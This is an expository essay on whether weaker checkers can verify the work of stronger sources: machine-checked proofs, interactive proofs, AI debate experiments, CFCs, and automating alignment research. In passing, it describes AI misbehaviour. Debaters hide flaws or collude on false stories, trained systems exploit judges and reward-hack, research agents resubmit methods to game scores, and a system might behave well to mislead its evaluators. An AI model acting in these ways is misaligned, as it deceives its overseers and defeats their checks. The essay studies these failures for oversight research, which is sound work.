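Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have a deeper objection, which they first published in 1979 with Alan Perlis. They hold that proof is a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem after others have read its proof, criticised it, generalised it and used its ideas elsewhere. A machine-checked proof that nobody can read contributes nothing to this process. They argue that it conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and conclude that it does not function as a proof.

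They propose a test in which a company that claims to have solved an important problem submits one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and sends somebody who can explain it and answer the audience's questions. Alpöge might have trouble explaining parts of his result. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense".

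The reply is that a single bit can be very useful. In one of the HeadTopics interviews, recorded before Alpöge's announcement, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was asked how he would react to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood. He said he would first check the formal statement, then run several different kernels and compare the results. If the results gave him high confidence, he would call the proof a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Researchers could then study it piece by piece.

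Hundreds or thousands of papers prove results by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Anyone who accepts the certificate can now drop that assumption from all of them. Hundreds of papers have also used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that certain problems in biology, databases and other fields can't be solved much faster than they are now. If the hypothesis is disproved, those arguments fail, and a programmer who had given up looking for a faster method has a reason to try again, even if she doesn't understand the disproof.

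DeMillo and Lipton point out that a theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X" is valid whether or not the hypothesis is true, but this does not help someone who needs X. They are right that verifying a proof does not mean understanding it, but they go too far in claiming that an unreadable proof has no use.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a more moderate position in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He would not say he knows such a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Following the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, he describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who refuses to believe anything without a reason. Lean can fill the sceptic's role, but a human sceptic also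 corrects her own intuitions along the way. Most mathematicians already accept some appeals to authority, because they use many theorems whose proofs they have never read, but now there may be some theorems whose proofs nobody has followed.

Until somebody understands a proof, mathematicians can use the result but not the ideas behind it. A new method for one problem often solves others, but people don't learn the method from a certificate. Impagliazzo told an interviewer that he would have preferred a human to disprove his hypothesis and explain the thinking, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. People who do not understand a proof are also less likely to notice that the theorem is not quite the one they wanted. Once a problem counts as solved, fewer people may look for a proof that explains it. DeMillo and Lipton quote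 Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" a subject in this way.

Some of the missing understanding may be recoverable. Letovsky, a computer scientist who studied how programmers understand code, suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that machine proofs may be hard to read partly because they lack useful definitions. Naming a pattern that occurs a thousand times could shorten a proof and reveal its structure. Other software could search for such patterns without changing what the proof establishes. This will not always work, because a much shorter proof may not exist.

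The mathematician Daniel Litt distinguishes proofs that are just badly explained from proofs so complex that nobody could read them in a lifetime. He thinks many mathematicians would work through the first kind with help from AI systems, but that a proof of the second kind would change little in their work beyond making them more confident of a conjecture they already believed. Researchers are now trying to turn Alpöge's 17-million-line proof into something specialists can follow, and nobody yet knows which kind it is.

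## How a weaker checker can question a stronger source

A checker can sometimes establish a fact by asking questions, even when nobody can give him a proof he could read. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and holds them out again. His friend then has to say whether he swapped them.

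If the balls really differ in colour, she will be right every time. If they don't, she can only guess and will be right about half the time. Someone guessing would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million attempts, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. After twenty correct answers, the man can be confident of a difference that he cannot see, even if he thinks his friend is a habitual liar.

He must first make sure that the balls are alike apart from any difference in colour, because his friend could use something like a scratch to tell them apart. He must also swap them unpredictably and out of her sight. If he swapped them on every second turn, she would soon learn the pattern and could answer correctly even if the balls were identical. A stranger who watched a video of the test would have no reason to be convinced, since the two of them could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

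### Interactive proofs

The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formally defined this kind of questioning in 1985. An interactive proof is a conversation between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying, and a verifier, who has much less computing power and can make random choices. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement, but no prover should be able to convince her of a false one, except with a small probability that she can reduce by repeating the conversation.

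The condition for false statements covers every strategy a prover could use, including ones the verifier would never think of. But a track record shows only how a source behaved on the cases that came up.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a quick verifier in this way whenever the answer is yes. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem means that a powerful enough prover could convince a verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem in a fairly short conversation, even if a computer would need billions of years to work it out. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Nobody knows a short certificate for that, because it would seem to need a reply to everything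 the opponent might do.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Shamir's proof built on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had designed shortly before. In this protocol, a prover claims to know the sum of a formula's values over a huge number of inputs, and the verifier checks the sum without adding up the values itself.

In a small example that can be worked on paper, the prover adds up the values of the formula g(x, y) = 2x + xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The four values are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the prover claims a total of 5. The conversation then goes as follows.

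1. The prover leaves x open and adds up the formula over y alone. This gives 2x + 3x, so he sends 5x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 5 = 5, which matches the claim.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10. The prover's expression gives 50, so he is now committed to the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 50.
3. The prover sends g(10, y), which is 20 + 10y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 20 + 30 = 50, which matches again.
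4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's expression gives 90. She works out g(10, 7) = 20 + 70 = 90 for herself and accepts the total.

As *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) points out, the last step is the only time the verifier calculates the formula herself.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 6. He cannot send 5x, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. He might send 4x + 1 instead, which gives 1 + 5 = 6 and passes. But two different straight lines meet at most once, and 4x + 1 and 5x meet at x = 1. If the verifier happens to pick 1, his line gives the true value, and he can tell the truth from then on. If she picks 10, his line gives 41 when the true value is 50, and he has to defend another false sum.

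He could try 20 + y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 20 + 21 = 41. This line meets the true one, 20 + 10y, only at y = 0. When the verifier picks 7, his line gives 27, but she calculates 90. In each of the two rounds he has at most one chance in 97 of escaping detection, so a false total goes undetected with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%.

The verifier must accept only straight lines, because a curve could cross the true line at more points. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) gives the general rule that a wrong polynomial of degree d agrees with the right one at at most d points. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) adds that counting the highest power of each variable separately gives a tighter bound. Here that bound is 2/97, compared with 4/97 if xy is counted as degree 2.

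With 40 variables, the sum would have more than a trillion values, but the verifier would need only 40 rounds. If she also replaced 97 with a 19-digit prime, she would accept a false total less than once in a trillion attempts. A cleverer prover would do no better, because he must send each expression before he learns which value she will pick.

### Debate between AI systems

Few questions people ask an AI system reduce to adding up a formula. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second AI system look for the lie instead. Two systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that said the most true and useful things. Developers would train systems on many such debates, hoping that honesty would be the best way to win.

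*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second system, the critic, says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system goes through the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a library of existing code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can then look up which version is in use without reading the rest of the change.

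A debate can reduce a large claim to one small enough for the judge to check. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Her opponent, Bob, asks her to split the count. She says 15 are below 50, which is true, and 11 are from 50 to 99, where there are only 10. Bob picks the upper half and asks her to split it again. Each time, at least one of her two counts must be too high, and Bob can pick that one. After seven splits, she may be claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge can check that 99 is 9 × 11. A count up to a billion would take only about 30 splits.

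Irving and his co-authors proved that, with perfect play and a judge who can settle small statements, debate can answer any question in PSPACE. In theory, then, an opponent who always knows where the lie is can replace the verifier's random choices. Whether this helps real judges depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They did not prove this claim, and said experiments would have to test it in each setting.

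"AI Safety via Debate" reports a first experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that could identify a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each in total. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. Part of this gain came from having only two digits to choose between. When the judge could pick any of the ten digits, and any wrong pick counted as a win for the dishonest debater, the honest debater still won 74.4% of the time.

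### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could expose Alice's false count because he always knew which half was wrong. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debates between people, mostly on simple physics questions with surprising answers, and found that an honest debater often doesn't know where the error is. According to their report, BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

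Cole's number, 2⁶⁷ − 1, shows how this can happen. In 1890, mathematicians knew that it was not prime but had not yet found its factors. Suppose that Alice claims then that it is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 12 billion. She divides the numbers from 2 to 12 billion into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but he can't tell which without finding the factor. Alice doesn't have to know either. If Bob guesses a range, he will probably guess wrong and lose.

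Changing the rule for deciding such debates does not help. If Bob loses whenever he cannot point to the error, false claims can win, but if the judge takes his word that there is an error somewhere, Bob can defeat every long argument, including sound ones. In this example, Bob could explain to the judge how mathematicians know that the number is not prime, but most disputed questions cannot be settled this way.

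An earlier form of debate avoided the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long even for an AI system to produce, although the system's own calculation is short.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob no longer has to find the false statement. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. She gets a reward only if she named the right direction, and its size depends on how far off his estimate was.

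In Cole's case, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. He then gives each of Alice's ten statements a 90% chance of being true, but her overall claim a 0% chance. If Alice cannot find the factor either, she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. When she divides that range into ten more, the error falls to about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from hiding a flaw so well that she cannot find it herself.

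### What the prover-estimator theorem assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average reward low using computation comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every smaller question into which she divides her claim.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each of its parts has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so the claim that most studies favour the drug is stable with ρ = 4. An argument with a hundred steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of failing and no two fail together, one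 of them is certain to fail.

If an argument is too delicate, Alice may lose even though she is right. The protocol therefore suits a body of evidence better than a long chain of deductions. The paper argues that rejecting delicate arguments is the safe way to err, since the protocol can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than "comparable effort" suggests. An honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate moves down to a smaller claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096. The bound on Bob's effort rises with the inverse square of the error he can tolerate, which must be smaller than Alice's reward. The bound also grows more than eightfold for every extra part into which Alice divides each claim.

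Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the July 2026 version corrects it by defining stability differently. Even with a sound theorem, developers would still need good human input and some guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies, according to *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a summary of work at the UK AI Security Institute.

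### How well debate has worked

In early experiments with people, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help judges answer questions about long texts, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Researchers later compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that these debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge strong ones in mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently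 beat letting the judge answer alone. The advantage in Khan's study may therefore have come mostly from debaters quoting useful passages, which helps less when the stronger party has better reasoning instead of more information.

Carro and her co-authors tested debate without a hidden text. Across five versions of the experiment, they asked 507 people about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and arranged for about half of the people to start with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

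An accuracy of 57.6% is a clear improvement on a bad start, but a coin toss would be right half the time, so it is a poor basis for relying on the verdict. Combining the votes of several judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised the figure to 65.3%. In a larger pool of judgments, those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only slightly more than a quarter of the total.

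Reading debates helped some AI judges and hurt others. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding judges did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. A panel of identical judges seems to follow its majority, whether or not the majority is right.

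*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, and how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones.

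| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

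Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges checked less once they had a critic. They tended to report the disagreement instead of testing it. The difference in solving ability does not explain the results by itself, since two of the code pairings have almost the same gap and only one of them gained.

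Where debate did help, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique. This differs greatly from the theory, in which the judge needs many rounds to narrow a large claim to a small one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

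### What happens as the gap in ability grows

In all these experiments the judge was at most moderately weaker than the debaters, but people may one day have to judge systems much further ahead of them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap. It measures the gap in Elo points, a chess rating scale on which a player who leads by 400 points should win about ten games in eleven. It considers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. At a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding back doors in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

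These figures come from a model fitted to games, so real debates may go differently. But even the best figure is close to 50%. In the sum-check protocol, by contrast, the checker accepts a false total with the same small probability however powerful the prover is.

Other studies suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern among their AI judges. But their human judges, who were presumably the furthest behind, still benefited, though people differ from AI models in more than ability.

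A very weak judge may do better with a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a protocol in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement together, step by step. It beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but was 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger groups. These results come from one pair of consultants. Cooperation also removes each consultant's reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and his co-authors warned that if a judge rewarded both systems for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent but false story.

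Debate may be more useful for training systems than for settling single questions, but training also gives systems practice at persuading the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weak AI judge to train a stronger system in mathematics. Compared with standard training on an AI judge's ratings, debate reduced reward hacking, which means getting high marks without doing the task well. But the paper predicts that systems trained by debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. It also notes that its judge and debaters were similar kinds of model, whereas people judging a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

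### Why the mathematical guarantees do not carry over

The verifier in the sum-check example could rely on her conclusion because the claim was exact and she could calculate g(10, 7) correctly. The theorem about debate depends on the same two conditions. It replaces the human judge with a quick procedure that is right, by definition, about the small statement the debate ends on.

A person who is right about 99 small statements out of 100 would do well if the statements came up at random, but a skilled debater can steer towards the one that person gets wrong. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge's mistakes were fairly widely spread when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies in debates were concentrated on 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Repeating the debate would not have helped much, because the judge would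 have made the same mistake again. The colour-blind man, by contrast, could reduce the risk of error by repeating his test, because a friend who was guessing had to be lucky every time.

Irving and his co-authors worried that judges would reject a sound argument against something they already believed, since people often judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. Carro's experiment suggests that debate can sometimes overcome this bias.

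Stating the claim exactly is often even harder. In a debate about how to improve a school, the sides may mean different things by "improve", and one can change its definition halfway through. Many such questions also depend on weighing several kinds of evidence together, while a debate follows one line of argument to its end. If each side can cite ten studies, refuting one may settle very little.

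A judge might also have to assess an argument that uses terms she doesn't understand. She can sometimes still check it. If the debaters agree that every X is a Y and that this thing is an X, she can conclude that it is a Y without knowing what either word means. But people rarely reason so mechanically about schools, and an AI system may depend on a concept that nobody has put into exact words.

Debate is most useful when it can narrow the disagreement to a fact the judge can look up, such as which version of a library a program uses. The debate about the school might end with one system predicting that a later start to the day will raise exam results and the other predicting that it won't. The judge would understand the disagreement, but she couldn't check which system was right until the school had tried the later start.

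## Outputs whose consequences cannot be checked in advance

Whether a drug, a machine or a plan is good depends on what it does after people start using it, and some of its effects may happen where nobody is looking. Mathematicians do not have to wait, as the judge did for the school's exam results, because nothing that happens later can make a proved theorem false.

### A safe gas for refrigerators

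In the 1920s, household refrigerators contained gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked its researcher Thomas Midgley to find a gas that was neither poisonous nor flammable. He and his colleagues settled on a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, reportedly within three days.

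Midgley and his colleagues put a guinea pig under a glass jar with the gas, and it was unharmed. They made a second batch, and the next guinea pig died. A contaminated ingredient had produced a poison, which they could easily wash out. Midgley later recalled that only one of their five bottles of the ingredient had been uncontaminated, and thought they would have given up if they had opened a different one first. In 1930 he demonstrated the gas to the American Chemical Society by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

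These tests gave correct answers. CFCs were much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced, and manufacturers went on to use them in air conditioners and spray cans. Nobody tested what happened to the gas after it escaped. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported finding traces of a CFC in the air all over the Atlantic, and wrote that they presented "no conceivable hazard".

The next year, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, explained how CFCs could do serious harm. CFCs react with almost nothing, so nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them, and over the years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms (Cl), which attack ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the ground from most of the harmful ultraviolet:

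Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is left over at the end of the cycle and can react again, so a single atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by about a third. Even the chemists' theory had not predicted this hole, because it left out reactions on ice particles in polar clouds. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987.

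Anyone could feel the cold air at once, but the harm came from chemical reactions more than twenty kilometres up. Midgley could hardly have checked for them, since the first chemical theory of the ozone layer appeared only in 1930. More thorough tests of the same kind would not have revealed the danger. The gas hardly reacted with anything, which made it harmless in a kitchen but also let it survive long enough to reach the ozone layer.

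### Yudkowsky's argument about powerful plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people would face this problem with every really important output of a very capable AI system. His 2022 list of dangers, on MIRI's website, is concerned with actions powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that would kill humanity. As a rough measure of the power required, he imagines destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI systems, although he does not recommend it. His argument about checking such actions has four steps:

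1. A system that is more capable than people in some field considers options that they would not think of, so they cannot go through all the possibilities themselves.
2. Whatever it proposes takes effect in the real world, which people only partly know, so they cannot tell from the proposal whether the consequences will be good.
3. If people can work out every effect of a system's plans before it acts, the system is weaker than they are in that field.
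4. Therefore no plan is both checkable by people beforehand and powerful enough to remove the danger from AI.

People can judge the option a system proposes without surveying the alternatives, even though a more capable system probably considers some that they would miss. Cole's audience could check his factors without knowing how many other numbers he had tried. The size of the search matters more when a system looks for whatever will satisfy its checkers, because it may find a plan that exploits a gap in their checks, just as a system that writes proofs may find a bug in Lean.

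The history of CFCs supports the claim that people cannot tell from a proposal what it will do in a world they only partly know. But some proposals depend on what people don't know much more than others. If an AI system suggests a shorter route for a delivery van, the van will still travel on ordinary roads, whereas a gas that leaks from millions of machines spreads through the whole atmosphere.

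The third step is the weakest because it assumes that if we could not have found a plan, we cannot check it. This is false in chess. A program can find a forced checkmate in six moves that a grandmaster overlooked, and an average club player can then confirm it by going through the possible replies. She knows everything that matters about the plan's effects, even though the program would beat her every time. But chess has fixed rules, and nothing off the board affects the result. With a plan for the real world, she might confirm that it would have the predicted effect but miss its other effects.

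People can miss a harm even when the source is no cleverer than they are. Midgley had no great advantage over the other chemists of his day, who overlooked the danger largely because nobody asked where the gas went. Molina and Rowland found it within months of asking, though by then other scientists had measured many of the reactions they needed. A weaker checker can therefore sometimes make up for a gap in ability by asking a good question.

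Yudkowsky adds that nobody could guarantee that they understood all the effects of a plan from an equally clever enemy who was trying to fool them. That is right, but people rarely have such a guarantee about anything. An engineer can't predict everything a new bridge will do to a town, but she can show that it will carry a given load. With an AI system's plan, people would mainly need to rule out disasters. They may be able to do this for some plans without foreseeing every other effect, though it is much harder if the system is trying to hide a disastrous one.

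The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the danger from AI must be ended by one enormous action. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, rejects this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, by contributing to safety research and producing convincing evidence of the risk. If he is right, no single output has to be so powerful, and people could check many smaller ones. Yudkowsky says that people have looked for a checkable plan that is powerful enough and have not found one, but this does not prove that such a plan is impossible.

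### Whether checking is easier than making

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking. In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives examples from several fields. In his own, theoretical computer science, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea that they could never have come up with. Physicists can see that general relativity explains the observations far more easily than they could have invented it. Someone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can find out whether it works without knowing how to build one. He thinks software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use the program and has clear explanations of it and good tests. He also believes that philosophy and ideas about AI safety are easier to check than to produce, though he admits that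 the evidence there is less objective.

Some of these examples involve trying the thing out, which people can't do with a plan they have to judge beforehand. Christiano thinks he could also tell a good computer chip from a bad one by studying its design and manufacturing process, but says he has less experience doing that.

John Wentworth thinks people often miss defects because they don't know what to look for. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find that it was making his life worse in some way he had missed. For example, a badly placed screen makes him hold his neck at an awkward angle without noticing, and when his neck hurts hours later, he has to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a defect that buyers don't notice.

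One of his examples is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It uses room air to carry heat away and blows that air out of the window, so warm outside air leaks in through gaps around doors and windows to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels only the cold air. Wentworth and Christiano have argued at length about how serious this defect is.

Wentworth argues that people cannot safely delegate the job of making an AI system safe if their survival depends on even one property that they cannot easily verify. He doesn't claim that everything important is hard to check. People could confirm that a system was accurate, fast and polite, and still not know whether it would turn against them.

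Some readers replied that he was attacking a claim Christiano had not made. Checking something can be hard and still be easier than making it. A hidden defect in a refrigerator is a reason not to buy one only if the buyer could build a better one herself more easily than she could find the defect.

Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. If checking a result is easier than producing it, people can save effort by having someone else produce it. But to know whether it's safe to act on the result, they have to be able to check it well enough. If a drug takes ten years to design and three to check, a company gains a lot by having an AI system design it, but a doctor who has to decide tomorrow whether to prescribe it still doesn't know whether it's safe.

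CFCs seem to have been far easier to make than to check, since Midgley's team needed only days and the danger went unnoticed for more than forty years. Christiano could answer that the team had made a gas that seemed safe, and that making a really safe one would have taken much longer. But a source that works to satisfy its checkers has a reason to stop once its output seems safe. If a million designs would pass an inspection and only a thousand of them were sound, a system that picked one of the million at random would deliver an unsound design 99.9% of the time.

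The same calculation would imply that most human designers can't be trusted, but their work is often sound. They don't pick designs at random, because most of them are trying to make something that works. Christiano also argues that someone who tries hard to make a chip that others will judge useful will usually make a useful one, because a convincing fake would be harder to produce. That seems right for chips, which people can switch on and test. People can't test an argument that an AI system is safe in the same way, so a convincing fake might be easier to produce than a sound argument.

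### Handing safety research to AI

This dispute matters for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this work may be enormous and urgent, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it alone. He wants AI systems to do much of it, but thinks people may have trouble telling whether the systems have done it well.

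He distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A reader can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims or by looking into the reputation of the professors who wrote it. People usually combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were far more intelligent than any human, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

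Knowing how an output was produced can also make up for weak checks on the output itself. A manager may be able to find a programmer's honest mistakes but not faults he has deliberately hidden. She can still rely on his code if she has good reason to think he isn't hiding anything. It is harder to find good reason to think this about an AI system.

Researchers can study how a system's behaviour carries over from work that people can check to work that they can't. For example, if they can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on the first level and see how well it does on the second. A good result gives them some reason to expect good work on the third. But the inference fails if the system is behaving well in order to mislead them.

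Carlsmith expects some kinds of safety research to be much easier for people to judge than others. The easiest is research where they only need to see whether a number has improved, such as how often a system gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. Experiments leave more room for interpretation, but scientists have a good record of judging them. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it, as they do in philosophy. He hopes that AI systems can first do a huge amount of experimental work, including work on better ways to check the rest.

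AI systems have already had some success when people could score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model, training it for about 30 minutes each time. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, and two of the three researchers were working with the company.

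A method's result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. This share was (s − b)/(1 − b), where b was the untrained model's score, s was the trained model's score and 1 was a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For example, the geometric mean of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.4. If any share was zero, the mean was zero too, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring another.

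For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on larger models. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This suggests that a method is much less likely to pass several different checks by accident than to pass one.

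Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. They do not consider this a direct comparison, because each human idea got one attempt, while the agents revised their methods repeatedly and the winning method was the best of roughly 150. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a test of the same ten kinds of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

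Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The larger limitation is that somebody had to know what to measure, because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark. Midgley's team also met its targets for toxicity and flammability.

The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that analyse tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the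 results as if reviewing them for a leading conference. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their judgement was much poorer. They tested reasonable ideas on small, hand-made or artificial data sets, gave up on them too soon and presented the weak negative results as findings. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same problems in a run on one of the questions.

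Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, which may do better. For now, the results fit Christiano's view in one respect, since the experts could easily recognise bad work on a question that had taken them months to answer. But obviously bad work does little harm, and the study does not show whether the same experts would have caught a hidden mistake in a polished paper.

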